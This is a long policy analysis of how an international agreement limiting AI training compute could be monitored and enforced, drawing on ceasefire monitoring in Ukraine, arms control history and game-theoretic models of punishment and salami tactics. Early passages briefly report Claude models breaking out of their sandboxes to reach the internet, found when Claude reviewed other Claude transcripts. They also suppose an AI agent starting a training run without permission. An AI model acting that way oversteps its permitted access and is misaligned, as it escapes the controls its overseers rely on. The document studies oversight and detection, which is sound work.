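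A developer would be less likely to overlook a large training run than a single web form, because the run occupies thousands of expensive chips. But a smaller run, or one that an AI agent started without permission, could easily go unnoticed for weeks. A government may therefore honestly report that it knows of no violation only because its companies haven't looked.

### Why most alarms would be false

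Anthropic's wider search began with a scan for signs of internet access, which flagged 9.2 million of the 481 million transcripts, or about 2 percent. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts and identified the same four break-ins, with no others as serious. Almost none of the flagged transcripts therefore involved a break-in.

AI inspectors would have the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose they check 400 facilities every week with a test that detects 90 percent of real violations and raises a false alarm at 1 percent of compliant facilities. Suppose also that there is one real violation per 5,000 facility-weeks, which is 0.08 a week, or about four a year.

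The test would catch 0.072 real violations a week (0.08 × 0.9). It would also raise four false alarms a week, because nearly all of the 400 facilities are complying and 1 percent of them set it off. The chance that any one alarm is real is

0.072 / (0.072 + 4.0) = 1.8 percent.

An inspectorate that published every alarm would make more than 200 false accusations a year. The test is fairly accurate, but violations are so rare that even a small error rate produces far more false alarms than real ones.

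A second check helps a lot if its errors are independent of the first check's errors. For example, inspectors might respond to an unusual power reading by repeating part of the declared computation. The table assumes that each further check has the same error rates as the first and inspectors drop an alarm as soon as one check fails to confirm it.

| | One check | Two checks | Three checks |
|---|---|---|---|
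| False alarms remaining per year | 208 | 2.1 | 0.02 |
| Chance that a remaining alarm is real | 1.8% | 62% | 99% |
| Share of real violations detected | 90% | 81% | 73% |

Each check also leads inspectors to dismiss some real violations. With three checks, they would miss about one real violation a year, compared with one every two and a half years if they acted on the first alarm. They can catch some of these by keeping unconfirmed alarms on file and looking more closely at a facility that sets off several.

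The improvement also depends heavily on the two checks being independent. If a tenth of the false alarms come from a fault that makes both checks wrong, such as an error in the facility's records, the chance that a twice-confirmed alarm is real falls from 62 percent to 13 percent. In Anthropic's search, Claude was reviewing the behaviour of other Claude models, so the reviewer and the models it reviewed might have shared some kinds of mistake. Inspectors would do better to use a different kind of evidence and different people for the second check.

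An alarm is also more likely to be real if it comes from a facility already under suspicion. Suppose a whistleblower's report has raised the chance of a violation at one facility from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 50. An alarm there is then 65 percent likely to be real, even without a second check. Inspectors should therefore treat it very differently from an alarm at a facility picked at random.

### An incident procedure for AI

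An AI agreement could reduce these delays and errors by setting out in advance what happens after an alarm. The table divides incidents by severity. It uses the training-run limit of 10^24 operations and the declaration threshold of 10^23 from the clause drafted earlier. The deadlines are proposals, since no AI agreement exists to test them.

| Gravity | Examples | Inspectors notify the joint commission | The state explains |
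|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | A monthly report is late; a chip's serial number is wrong | In the next monthly summary | Within 30 days |
| Serious | The inspectors' count is more than 10 percent above the declared one; a developer failed to declare a run above 10^23 | Within 72 hours of a confirmed alarm | Within 14 days |
| Grave | A run appears to be heading past 10^24; a large cluster is undeclared; guards refuse entry to inspectors | Within 12 hours of the first credible sign | First answer within 24 hours, full answer within 14 days |

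Inspectors won't know at first what happened in an incident, so they would have to classify it by how serious it might turn out to be, and could downgrade it later. They would have to report a grave suspicion to the commission before making a second check, so the notice should be confidential and describe the incident as unconfirmed.

Governments and developers would have to meet the same notification deadlines for anything they found themselves, counted from when they first had reason to suspect a violation. They would also have to look for violations. The agreement could require developers to search their logs weekly for undeclared training, and inspectors could occasionally plant a harmless test case to see how long a developer takes to report it. Weekly searches would be too slow for the largest sites, which would need continuous monitoring. The ten-thousand-chip cluster in the earlier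 examples, for instance, can pass the limit in about three days.

The right to explain protects honest states from the many false alarms. Inspectors would show the state the evidence, apart from anything that could identify a whistleblower, and publish the state's answer with their finding. If the state blames a broken sensor, inspectors should test it. The right must not turn into a veto like the one the chairmen had in South Sudan, so inspectors would go ahead if the state didn't answer by the deadline.

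Inspectors can resolve some doubts only by visiting the site. Under the chemical weapons treaty, a state may wait up to 108 hours after inspectors arrive in the country before letting them into the site of a challenge inspection. In that time, the ten-thousand-chip cluster could perform more than one and a half times the permitted computation. An AI agreement would need to guarantee entry within about 24 hours, which is realistic only if inspectors already live in the country. Until they get in, the state would have to preserve all logs and leave the chips and cables where they are. A missing log would then count as a violation, like a gap in sensor data.

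In the final report, inspectors should state separately whether a violation occurred, who committed it and whether it was deliberate, because the strength of the evidence for each may differ greatly. They might be 98 percent confident that a run passed the limit and 90 percent confident that a particular company's systems carried it out, but only 60 percent confident that its managers knew. A single verdict of "violation" would hide the doubt about what the managers knew, and that doubt could determine whether the other government treats the run as an accident or as the start of a race. Inspectors who disagree should each give their own figures.

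Such percentages are useful only if they are accurate. Trials in which a team tries to cheat could also test their accuracy, if the trials included innocent faults as well. If only seven in ten of the findings that monitors label 90 percent certain are right, the monitors are overconfident and should lower their figures before they accuse a government.

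## Graduated responses to violations

Once inspectors have confirmed a violation, somebody has to decide how to respond. The American strategist Fred Iklé wrote about this problem in a January 1961 *Foreign Affairs* article, "After Detection—What?". Governments were then discussing a ban on nuclear tests, and most of the debate was about how to detect secret ones. Iklé argued that detection alone would not deter a government that expected to "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

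A year earlier, Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, had distinguished four possible reactions: an outcry in world opinion, a political response by the injured country, military measures that restore the situation as it would have been without the agreement, and measures that go further. According to Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, Iklé expected the outcry to fade quickly. Sanctions would worry cautious governments more than adventurous ones, and the injured country might drop them to protect policies it cared about more. Restoration would leave a detected violator no worse off than if it had never signed, while an undetected one would come out ahead. Iklé described the cheater's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". Only measures beyond restoration seemed likely to deter well, but they required the injured country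 to spend more on defence and risk a faster arms race.

Under an AI agreement, restoration would mean that the injured state resumes the training it had given up. This threat deters violations in Gan's model because both countries value the pause at 2.5 and an open race at only 1.0. A government confident of winning might value the race at 2.5 or more, and it would then lose nothing by getting caught.

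### Why neither ignoring a breach nor ending the agreement works

If nobody responds to violations, parties gain by cheating. The opposite policy is to end the agreement permanently at the first violation, which game theorists call a grim trigger. It deters cheating well when monitors see everything and nobody makes mistakes. If the prisoner's dilemma described earlier is repeated every month, a cheater under this policy gets 5 instead of 3 in the first month, but only 1 in every month after that.

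In the theory of repeated games with imperfect monitoring, each side observes only a signal of what the other did, such as an incident report, and the signal is sometimes wrong. Suppose that a month in which both sides comply has a 5 percent chance of producing an apparent violation, through an accident or a mistaken finding, and that a month in which one side cheats has a 50 percent chance. Under a grim trigger, which ends cooperation permanently after the first apparent violation, an agreement between two parties that always comply would last 20 months on average and have only a 29 percent chance of lasting two years (0.95^24).

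A temporary punishment works better. Suppose every apparent violation suspends the limit for both sides for three months. Honest parties then alternate between about 20 months worth 3 each and three months worth 1 each, for an average of 2.74. Each suspension loses them 3 × (2.74 − 1), or about 5.2. Cheating for a month raises the chance of a suspension by 45 percentage points, so the expected loss is about 2.3, more than the gain of 2. With a two-month suspension, the expected loss would be only 1.6, and a party would gain by cheating. The parties should therefore choose the shortest punishment that still deters cheating, because they will also suffer it after every accident.

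Suspending an agreement in response to a violation works only if the parties can later restore what they had. Soldiers can stop shooting again after three months, but three months of unrestricted AI training would leave behind models that nobody can reliably take back. An AI agreement therefore needs penalties that hurt the violator while the limit stays in force.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found penalties of roughly this kind among people who share forests, fisheries and irrigation systems. In arrangements that lasted, penalties usually rose with the number or seriousness of a person's offences. According to *Taking sanctioning seriously* (De Moor, Farjam and colleagues, 2021), Ostrom cared less that offenders were punished than that the punishment was forgiving at first.

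The evidence for graduated sanctions is mixed. *Graduated sanctioning, endogenous institutions and sustainable cooperation in common-pool resources* (van Klingeren and Buskens, 2023) found that they worked better in the long term than strict sanctions in a laboratory game about a shared resource. De Moor and colleagues studied the rules of 24 Dutch, English and Spanish commons that had lasted at least 180 years. They found that graduated sanctions mattered less than Ostrom had suggested, and that commoners used them mainly against immediate threats to the resource. Commoners who governed themselves used fewer sanctions of any kind. But the archives record only formal penalties, so they omit informal ones such as an angry visit from a neighbour. The sample also excludes commons that collapsed early, so it can't show whether commons without graduated sanctions failed more often.

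Ostrom studied shared resources such as village forests, where a villager who takes too much firewood doesn't gain the power to seize the forest. Mild first penalties are therefore reasonable for minor violations such as a late report or a miscounted chip. A forbidden training run could give the violator far more power, and Ostrom's work gives little reason to start gently with one.

### How large a penalty, and how soon

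Delay raises the penalty needed to outweigh the gain from cheating, because the violator keeps gaining until somebody acts. If cheating yields *g* a month, inspectors have a probability *p* of detecting it each month, and the response comes *D* months after detection, the penalty has to exceed

g × (1/p + D).

If cheating yields one unit a month, the monthly chance of detection is 25 percent, and adjudication takes three months, a violator gains about seven units on average before any response: four before detection and three during adjudication. The penalty must exceed that gain to deter cheating. The table shows how the gain changes with a better or worse procedure.

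| Procedure | Units gained before the response |
|---|---|
| As above | 7 |
| Monthly chance of detection doubles to 50 percent | 5 |
| Adjudication takes one month | 5 |
| The activity stops as soon as inspectors detect it | 4 |
| Adjudicators uphold only half of the cases, and the violator carries on after each acquittal | 14 |

Stopping the activity immediately, even provisionally, does more good than doubling the chance of detection. If adjudicators let half of the violators go, the loss is far greater than the gain from either improvement.

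Inspections can also reduce the gain from evasion. *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections* (1989) accounts for both this effect and the higher chance of detection. A government that has to scatter its chips among small sites to hide them will train models more slowly. If this halves its monthly gain, the penalty needed to deter it falls from 7 to 3.5.

The formula assumes that a penalty still hurts after seven months. But by then a violator may have a decisive advantage and be able to ignore it. With a breakout time of *w* months, detection has to come within the first *w* − *D* months, and the chance of that is

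1 − (1 − p)^(w − D).

If the chance of detecting a violation is 25 percent a month and adjudication takes three months, the chance of responding in time is 82 percent when breakout takes nine months and 58 percent when it takes six. If breakout takes three months or less, the chance is zero, however severe the penalty. In Gan's model, the catch-up time falls below six months after two years of a pause, so a procedure that was fast enough when the agreement was signed could become too slow.

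### What ceasefire parties do after a breach

After most ceasefire violations, liaison officers or local commanders contact each other and try to stop the shooting before it spreads. Disputed incidents may then go to a joint investigation or commission. The Global Observatory's *What Would It Take for a Ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine* (2025), by the researcher Cedric de Coning, warns that parties often use such joint bodies to continue their conflict by withholding information and arguing over every issue.

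A commander may also punish his own soldiers. This places no burden on the other side and avoids the humiliation of outside punishment, but it works only if the leadership disapproves of what the soldiers did. Public censure comes next, followed by the loss of benefits such as aid or trade. Roberts reports that the American negotiator Robert Gallucci said sanctions played an important part in changing North Korea's decisions during the nuclear crisis of the 1990s. Any such effect did not last, since North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003.

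Sanctions also need a coalition, and states have little reason to join one if the violation doesn't threaten them. Roberts notes that Middle Eastern governments took little interest in North Korea's breach of the treaty, and East Asian governments took little interest in Iraq's.

Outside enforcement is very rare. De Coning points out that no ceasefire operation has had a mandate to use force to stop the parties from attacking each other. Monitors don't promise to intervene, though a foreign government may.

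### The July 2020 measures in Ukraine

Charap and colleagues point out that the Minsk agreements had no procedure for adjudicating incidents and no sanctions for non-compliance. On 22 July 2020, the negotiators tried to fill part of this gap by agreeing on seven measures, which took effect on 27 July. The OSCE's *Press Statement of Special Representative Grau after the regular Meeting* (2020) reproduces them.

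The measures banned all firing, as well as offensive, reconnaissance and sabotage operations. Each side was to discipline its own violators and notify the coordinator of the talks, who would tell the other participants. A coordination mechanism was to deal with incidents. Troops could return fire only against an offensive operation, only if their top leadership ordered it, and only after an attempt to use the mechanism had failed. Each side also had to report any such order to the negotiators.

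Violence fell sharply. The table draws on two OSCE *Status Reports* (2020 and 2021), an analysis by the conflict database ACLED (2020), and Crisis Group's *Visualising the Dynamics of Combat and Negotiations in Donbas* (2021). ACLED's totals are much smaller than the OSCE's because ACLED counts clashes and attacks, while the OSCE counted individual explosions and bursts of fire.

| What the source counted | Before | After | Fall |
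|---|---|---|---|
| Violations, two weeks (OSCE) | 8,094 | 256 | 97% |
| Clashes and attacks, three months (ACLED) | 3,046 | 542 | 82% |
| Violations, one year (OSCE) | 240,985 | 47,029 | 80% |
| Combatants killed by live fire, seven months (Crisis Group) | 82 | 36 | 56% |
| Civilians killed or injured by live fire, seven months (Crisis Group) | 50 | 5 | 90% |

The Kyiv Post had already declared the truce a failure in an article headlined *Controversial ceasefire in Donbas war zone fails within minutes*. Under Park's first-shot rule it had failed, since the OSCE recorded 111 violations on the first day. But the OSCE recorded only 44 on the twelve calmest days of that fortnight. A party that had ended the agreement over the first day's shooting would have given up the quietest period of the war.

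The measures may not be the only reason the truce worked. ACLED notes that negotiators spent more than half a year on them, about twice as long as usual, and that Ukraine had replaced almost its entire delegation. It also suggests that protests in Belarus and the war between Armenia and Azerbaijan distracted the Kremlin. The main protests and the war began after the truce, so they could help explain why it lasted but not why the shooting first stopped.

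The discipline clause was probably not decisive either. A truce in July 2019 had already called for disciplinary measures, according to Ukrinform's *TCG* (2019), but that truce was weaker and shorter-lived. Euromaidan Press' *New Ukraine ceasefire agreement officializes Donetsk-Luhansk militaries* (2020) pointed out that the 2020 clause did not specify the punishments. Crisis Group gives more weight to the restriction on return fire, which the 2019 truce lacked. That is plausible, because a soldier who has to wait for orders from the top can't turn a stray shot into an exchange. However, many of the more than 20 earlier truces had also strictly banned engaging the enemy, according to the Kyiv Post.

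The truce weakened gradually. Violations rose from 339 in the last two weeks of November to 921 in the first two weeks of December, according to the OSCE (2020). By mid-July 2021 there were 3,600 in two weeks, 14 times as many as in the first two weeks of the truce but still less than half the number just before the truce. The European Institute of Peace's *Dangerous Stalemate* (2022) states that the truce had collapsed by the end of 2020, which is too strong given these figures.

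One reason for the decline was that the coordination mechanism never worked. The measures assigned coordination to the joint centre "in its current setting", but Russian officers had left the centre in 2017. Russia took this wording to mean that Ukrainian officers would deal with the separatists who had replaced the Russians. Ukraine avoided direct contact because it might imply recognition of the separatists. In October 2021 Ukrainian forces captured a man wearing the joint centre's markings. The incident escalated quickly because the sides had no working channel, and the OSCE temporarily halted its operations in separatist territory. EIP proposed that the OSCE carry messages between the two sides around the clock, but the proposal was published in February 2022, the month of Russia's full-scale invasion.

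The political talks were also going badly. Crisis Group says violence rose steadily from December 2020 and argues that both sides had less reason for restraint once the talks lost momentum. A Ukrainian commander had told its researchers that the army needed to fight or disengage.

### Building confidence or punishing

Many practitioners would not take Ukraine as evidence that monitors should have punished violators. *Ceasefire monitoring* (Buchanan, Clayton and Ramsbotham, 2021) reports on four workshops with more than 200 participants, including mediators, researchers and conflict parties. It concludes that monitoring is better at building confidence and channels of communication than at policing violations. Punishment can make a party defensive and lead it to abandon its commitments. It can also endanger monitors and their informants, whose safety often depends on appearing neutral.

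Charap and colleagues, by contrast, want any new ceasefire in Ukraine to have strong mechanisms to identify, punish and deter non-compliance. The disagreement is smaller than it seems, because Buchanan and colleagues also record the argument that monitors' information has to lead to political, economic or reputational penalties that outweigh the gains from a breach. Their example is South Sudan, where even serious violations had no meaningful consequences and monitoring seems to have done little to reduce violence. Much of the disagreement is therefore about who should punish violations. Inspectors can report violations and keep their access while a commission or a government imposes the penalties.

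The remaining disagreement depends on the cause of the violation. If a subordinate made a mistake and the leaders on both sides want the agreement to hold, punishing the state achieves little and gives everyone a reason to hide mistakes. An AI developer that expects a heavy fine for any violation it finds in its own logs will search them less carefully. Punishment makes sense when leaders have chosen to cheat because they gain from it, if someone is able and willing to punish them.

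The events of July 2020 give some support to both camps. The two armies cut violations by 97 percent within two weeks of their leaders' orders, so most of the earlier shooting must have been within their control. They did so without any outside penalty, which suggests that leaders who want quiet don't need one. But when the talks stalled and their interest in quiet faded, nothing else restrained them, and the threat of a penalty might have helped. Park's statistical estimate for enforcement clauses is too imprecise to settle the matter.

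NIPP (2021), an American policy institute, lists questions to ask about a violator, including what it hoped to gain, whether it had accepted the agreement willingly, and whether the breach was blatant or ambiguous. Inspectors will rarely know the answers at first, but they can learn from how the state reacts to a mild request, such as one for an extra inspection. Suppose that a breach is equally likely to be deliberate or accidental, and that 60 percent of deliberate violators would refuse the inspection, as would 10 percent of honest states, to protect their secrets. A refusal would then raise the chance that the breach was deliberate from 50 to 86 percent (0.6 / 0.7), and agreement would lower it to 31 percent (0.4 / 1.3). Starting with a mild request therefore helps inspectors identify deliberate violators without treating honest states harshly.

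### A ladder for an AI agreement

Verjee and Sticher advise monitors who want to deter violations to plan in advance how they will respond and what would make them escalate. The table applies this advice to an AI agreement, assuming a breakout time of about six months. Its deadlines are untested proposals.

| Step | Who decides | How fast | Could it act within the breakout time? |
|---|---|---|---|
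| Query | The inspectors | Sent the same day; first answer within 24 hours if the suspicion is grave | Yes, but the computing continues |
| Extra inspection | The inspectors, or either party from its yearly quota | Entry within 24 hours | Yes |
| Suspension of a facility | The chief inspector for 14 days, then the joint commission | Within 24 hours of a confirmed finding | Yes, if the host government obeys |
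| Limits on chip supply | Supplier states, under a rule agreed in advance | New shipments stop within weeks | Mostly not, because installed chips keep running |
| Suspension of reciprocal duties | The injured government, after the commission has had seven days to act | Legal effect at once; new training takes weeks or months | Possibly, if it has chips ready |
| Withdrawal | Any party | Six months' notice, if the parties copy START | No |

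Inspectors should be able to skip steps in the graduated response. A late report warrants a query, but a training run that is about to pass the limit should be suspended within hours. A large cluster can pass the limit long before it gives anyone a decisive advantage, so the early steps should aim to stop a run within days, while the later ones have to work within months.

Suspending a facility is the most useful step because it both stops the gain and penalizes the violator. Idle chips are also easy to monitor. If a government secretly ran 10,000 chips for the seven months in the calculation above, it would gain 70,000 chip-months of computing. The commission could outweigh that gain by shutting down 20,000 of the government's lawful chips for more than three and a half months. This is a minimum, since a month of forbidden training is probably worth more than a month of ordinary use.

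The chief inspector will sometimes shut down a compliant facility. In the earlier example, more than a third of twice-confirmed alarms were false. The agreement should provide compensation for mistaken suspensions, and the inspectors should complete a third check within the 14 days. If they then confirm the violation, the suspension should continue even if the commission deadlocks.

Limits on chip supply would affect countries very unequally. The United States and its partners could withhold advanced chips from China, but China could not restrict American chip supplies to a comparable degree and would need another form of pressure, such as limiting its exports of rare earth metals. Chinese negotiators would be unlikely to accept a set of graduated penalties if one of them applied only to China. Instead, each government could deposit money with a neutral institution when it signs the agreement,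 and forfeit part of it after a confirmed violation.

### Retaliation without a spiral

When a government suspends its own duties in response to a breach, it does something the agreement would otherwise forbid. If the original finding was wrong, or the other side disputes it, each government will see itself as the victim. Suppose each side in the prisoner's dilemma copies what the other did the month before. After one mistaken accusation, they take turns cheating and complying. Each gets 5 one month and −2 the next, an average of 1.5, which is half of what each would get if both complied.

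The size of each response determines whether the dispute dies down. If each side retaliates with 90 percent of the harm it believes it suffered, the tenth response is about a third of the original breach. If each retaliates with 110 percent, perhaps because it feels its own losses more keenly, the tenth is 2.6 times as large. An AI agreement could therefore cap retaliation somewhat below the inspectors' estimate of the breach, set an end date for it, and forbid the original violator from retaliating in turn. Iklé would object that a response smaller than the breach can't deter. On its own it would not, so the violator should also face a separate penalty, such as a closed facility or a forfeited deposit.

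The July 2020 rule on return fire suggests further safeguards. Only the head of government should be able to order retaliation, and only after giving the joint commission a chance to resolve the dispute. The order should state exactly which duty the government is suspending. A government should never be allowed to suspend inspections. After the UN Command ended inspections in South Korea, neither side had neutral evidence about the other. If a government resumes some training but still allows inspections, its rival can at least see how much training it is doing.

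Requiring six months' notice of withdrawal protects the other parties if a government simply changes its mind, because that government must keep to the limits in the meantime. But a government that has discovered a grave breach can't wait six months when the violator's breakout time is shorter than that. It should be able to suspend the limit within days, once the inspectors have confirmed the breach.

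### When the violator has a veto

The United Nations Security Council is the usual place to take a serious breach of an arms control treaty. Roberts describes it as the court of last resort under the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons treaties. But the United States and China both have vetoes, so the Council could not punish either of them for breaking an AI agreement.

The agreement can avoid part of this problem by making penalties take effect automatically after a confirmed finding unless the parties agree to cancel them. A veto would then block the cancellation and leave the penalty in force. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a similar rule: UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to continue their suspension. This removes the legal obstacle, but a great power can still ignore the penalty and keep its data centres running.

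Other governments might not help much. Many depend on American or Chinese technology and might see a forbidden training run in either country as a distant threat. They would also want convincing evidence. In the "Yellow Rain" affair of the 1980s, the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using chemical and biological weapons. According to Roberts, its failure to prove this led many friendly governments to distrust American evidence. Findings by an international inspectorate would be harder to dismiss, but a government that wanted to avoid imposing sanctions could still claim to doubt them.

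The main deterrent against a determined great power would therefore be its rival's ability to resume development. To make that threat credible, the rival would need chips, engineers and research ready to use. But these preparations would also shorten its own breakout time and make its promises harder to believe. The parties could reduce this danger by keeping reserve chips disconnected and under joint guard, with a waiting period of a few weeks before anyone could use them. The wait would have to give the other side time to notice while still allowing the reserve to be running before a violator could break out.

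## Small and repeated violations

The threat to resume an AI race may deter a large breach, but it isn't credible against a small one. No government would abandon a working agreement because its rival had 5 percent more chips than the cap allows. The rival knows this and can add another 5 percent the next year. Strategists use the term "salami tactics" for gaining through a series of violations, each too small to provoke a serious response.

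### Why defenders give way

The term "salami tactics" goes back at least to the late 1940s, when the Hungarian communist leader Mátyás Rákosi compared disposing of his rivals to slicing salami, according to *Salami Tactics* (2021). In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of the 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling explains the method with a child whose parents have told him to stay out of the water. The child sits on the bank and puts his feet in, then stands up, then wades, and soon his parents are shouting at him to stay where they can see him.

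Schelling thought a truce could erode in the same way. Nobody starts a war because a few drunken soldiers wander across a border, so every commitment has a threshold below which it doesn't operate, and usually nobody knows exactly where it is. A trespasser can look for it by crossing the line a little. He can say it was a mistake if the other side objects, and otherwise he carries on and the crossing becomes a precedent.

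*Salami Tactics* presents a formal model in which a defender retaliates only if the influence it expects to save, now and later, is worth more than what it would lose by retaliating. Suppose the defender would lose 20 units by retaliating, and each slice of influence the aggressor takes is worth 5. A defender who considers each slice on its own will accept ten and lose 50. If it had known from the start that ten were coming, it would have retaliated at the first, provided that this would stop the rest. An aggressor therefore has good reason to make each slice look like the final one.

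In this model, slicing is most attractive when retaliating would harm the defender, the defender probably can't reverse the gain, each step is easy, the defender doesn't fear further steps, and the aggressor expects more opportunities. An AI agreement could easily meet most of these conditions, because retaliation would mean resuming a race that both sides wanted to avoid, nobody can reliably take back a trained model, and a government can blame a small overrun on a company's bookkeeping.

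Foresight doesn't always save the defender. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, models two states that divide territory, where the share each holds today affects its chances in a war tomorrow. Both know everything about each other, yet the defender may still concede one slice after another. If it values all territory equally, the slicing stops only at a division where

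1 − p(x) − C = 1 − x.

Here *x* is the aggressor's share, p(x) is the aggressor's chance of winning a war, and *C* is the defender's cost of fighting as a share of everything at stake. The left side is what the defender can expect from a war, and the right side is what it still holds.

Suppose each side starts with half the territory and an equal chance of winning a war, and *C* is 0.1. If each extra percentage point of territory raises the aggressor's chance of winning by half a point, the slicing stops when the aggressor has 70 percent. The defender would then have a 40 percent chance of winning a war. Subtracting 10 points for *C* leaves 30 percent, which equals the share of territory it still holds. If each extra point of territory raises the aggressor's chance by a full point, no division satisfies the equation, and the aggressor ends up with everything.

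A rival can tolerate some small violations of a limit on computing if a few thousand extra chips bring only a slightly better model. But if those chips speed up the research that leads to the next model, each violation makes the following one easier to commit and harder for the rival to resist.

Fearon also found that the defender may fight if the aggressor can't make each encroachment small enough. This can either freeze the existing division or start a war. Negotiators could apply the idea by requiring unused chips to be stored in sealed batches of 1,000, so that nobody can quietly add one chip at a time. But a seal that breaks by accident would then look like a serious breach.

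### Slicing, probing and accident

Suppose inspectors find that a developer trained a model with 4 percent more computation than it declared. The developer may be slicing, in which case it wants to keep the extra computation and take more next time. It may be probing, in which case it mainly wants to find out whether anyone notices. Or someone may have made a mistake.

A series of small violations often shows whether they are deliberate, which a single incident rarely does, because honest mistakes usually go in both directions. If a developer is as likely to overstate as to understate, the chance that ten errors in a row all favour it is 1 in 1,024. A badly calibrated meter would produce the same pattern, though, so inspectors should test the meter first. They can also look at how the developer responds to a query. A developer that made a mistake will normally correct it, while one that is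 deliberately exceeding the limits in small steps will try to keep what it gained.

It also helps to know how much control the leaders have. The July 2020 truce suggested that leaders in the Donbas could stop most of the shooting when they wanted to, and so did an earlier pause. Alexander Hug, the deputy head of the OSCE's monitoring mission in Ukraine, told a briefing in November 2017 that when the two sides agreed to stop shooting for the start of the school year, all 500 kilometres of the front line fell quiet within an hour (Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe, *Ukraine*, 2018).

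Monitoring can itself give a party reasons to break the rules. Verjee sets out four in *Theorizing conflict opponent noncompliance from ceasefire monitoring* (2025):

- **Sending a signal.** A unit that fires at a monitors' drone demonstrates its strength and resolve to the enemy, at less risk than if it fired at the enemy.
- **Influencing how monitors work.** A party might keep monitors busy with violations involving small arms so that they pay less attention to its heavy weapons.
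- **Testing what monitors detect.** A party can learn which weapons they notice, in which places, and how quickly.
- **Checking whether anyone imposes a cost.** A party can commit a minor violation and wait to see what foreign governments do with the report.

A party may test the monitors without planning to cheat. It may want to know whether they would catch the other side, or to convince its own subordinates that they would be caught. These explanations are still a theory, supported by cases from Kosovo, South Sudan, Sri Lanka and Ukraine but not by measurement.

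An AI developer could test inspectors by filing a declaration a week late. Inspectors can make such tests less useful by reporting all minor incidents in the same way, for instance in the monthly summary proposed earlier. The developer would then learn that the inspectors had noticed, but not when or how.

### Creeping forward in eastern Ukraine

Both armies in the Donbas spent years edging towards each other. In January 2016 Hug said the monitors had seen this for several months, according to the Ukraine Crisis Media Center's *OSCE SMM registers a tendency for the sides to re-position closer towards* (2016). People often called the land between the armies a "grey zone", which made an advance sound like moving into land that neither side held. Hug called the grey zone a myth and said there were only areas that one side or the other did not effectively control.

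*Ukraine's 'Creeping Advances'* (Aliyev 2018) lists most of the Ukrainian gains in the table. The separatists also advanced, and had already made a much larger gain by taking Debaltseve in February 2015.

| Date | Advance |
|---|---|
| From December 2015 | Both sides close in on the village of Pikuzy |
| October 2016 | Ukrainian forces take ground near Svitlodarsk |
| Late 2016 | Ukrainian forces enter the town of Novoluhanske and the industrial zone of Avdiivka |
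| November 2017 | Ukrainian forces enter the village of Travneve |
| January–February 2018 | Ukrainian forces enter Katerynivka and Novooleksandrivka |
| May 2018 | Ukrainian forces reach the outskirts of Horlivka |

Ukrainian soldiers took the town of Novoluhanske at one in the afternoon without firing a shot, hidden in trucks that looked like the local pig farm's. Their commander told RFE/RL (*Anxious Ukraine Risks Escalation In 'Creeping Offensive'*) that the separatists worked out what had happened at 8:45 that evening and began shelling. The Ukrainian defence minister argued that the army had broken no rule because it had stayed on its own side of the contact line in the Minsk agreement.

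That defence addressed where the troops were, but not what they had done. Aliyev points out that the September 2014 memorandum banned offensive operations by either side, and Hug (2017), in *Pikuzy*, wrote that both had also agreed not to move their positions forward. Ukrainian officials told Aliyev's sources that they were only securing dangerous spots. Ukraine could therefore justify each advance as lawful or defensive while the armies kept getting closer.

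By 26 November 2017, OSCE monitors were checking reports that Ukrainian troops had moved into the village of Travneve four or five days earlier. A soldier at a nearby checkpoint told them that his unit now controlled the village, and four residents confirmed by telephone that the troops were there. The latest aerial images the OSCE cited were from 13 November, before the move. In its daily report, the OSCE set out this evidence but did not rule on whether the advance was a violation. From 28 November, mines on the road kept the monitors out, according to DFRLab's *Changes in the Line of Contact in the Donbas* (2017).

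The monitors had established the main facts within days, and nothing in these accounts suggests that anyone faced consequences. The following February, Hug announced that Ukrainian troops had moved forward near Novooleksandrivka (Interfax-Ukraine, *OSCE SMM observes Ukrainian army advance in western Luhansk region*, 2018). Aliyev believes the advances were meant partly to test how Russia would react, and found no visible reaction by July 2018.

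The exception was Avdiivka, whose industrial zone linked two separatist areas and so was worth more to the separatists than a village. They launched a large counter-attack at the end of January 2017, which failed after a week of fighting. Hug wrote later that year that forward moves always came before such flare-ups. This is a good reason to treat an advance as a violation even if nobody fires, but it doesn't show how many advances led to no flare-up.

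Looking only at Ukraine's advances would also give a misleading picture of who was breaking the agreement. In late November 2017, the OSCE counted 18 heavy weapons in violation of the withdrawal lines in government areas and 99 in separatist areas. One party can commit small, repeated violations of one kind while its opponent commits more violations of another kind, and each will then cite the other's conduct to excuse its own.

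### How ten tolerated steps add up

Suppose an agreement caps a country at 100,000 chips, and inspectors overlook any increase of up to 5 percent since their last count. The country adds 5 percent ten times.

| Number of increases | Chips | Amount over the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 105,000 | 5% |
| 2 | 110,250 | 10.25% |
| 3 | 115,763 | 16% |
| 5 | 127,628 | 28% |
| 10 | 162,889 | 63% |

Every increase was within the tolerance, but the country is now 63 percent over its cap. If the agreement also had a cumulative limit of 10 percent, the country would have broken it with the second increase.

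A 5 percent tolerance would allow at most 5,000 extra chips if inspectors always measured from the original 100,000. But if each tolerated count becomes the baseline for the next, the excess can keep growing, much as armies in the Donbas used each new trench as the starting point for their next move.

Deadlines can slip in the same way. The clause drafted earlier requires developers to declare a large training run 30 days before it starts. If the first declaration is three days late and each later one slips by another three days, the tenth arrives on the day its run begins. Inspectors who compare each declaration only with the previous one would see only a three-day change each time.

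### What slicing would look like under an AI agreement

The drafted clause requires a declaration for any run above 10^23 operations, so a developer could train ten models with 9.9 × 10^22 operations each and declare none of them. This is allowed if the models are separate products, but if they are experiments for a single large model, the developer has done nearly 10^24 operations of preparatory work without declaring it. The clause adds together all computing that contributes to the same model, but inspectors would struggle to prove that a lesson from one experiment had shaped another model.

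Developers can also reclassify work. Using a model to answer customers' questions is ordinary service, but if a company saves the best answers and trains a new model on them, the clause counts the computing that produced them as part of the training. A company could hide this by relabeling a little more of its training work as customer service each quarter. Inspectors would have to notice that declared training kept falling while new models kept appearing.

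Another method is to move the computing to places or uses that the rules don't cover, such as an exempt military laboratory or rented chips in a country outside the agreement. Owners could also split their chips among small sites. The clause requires them to declare only clusters of about 960 or more of the example's chips, so ten clusters of 900 would go undeclared, but together they could reach the limit in just over three days. The duty to declare should therefore apply to all the chips an owner controls, wherever they are.

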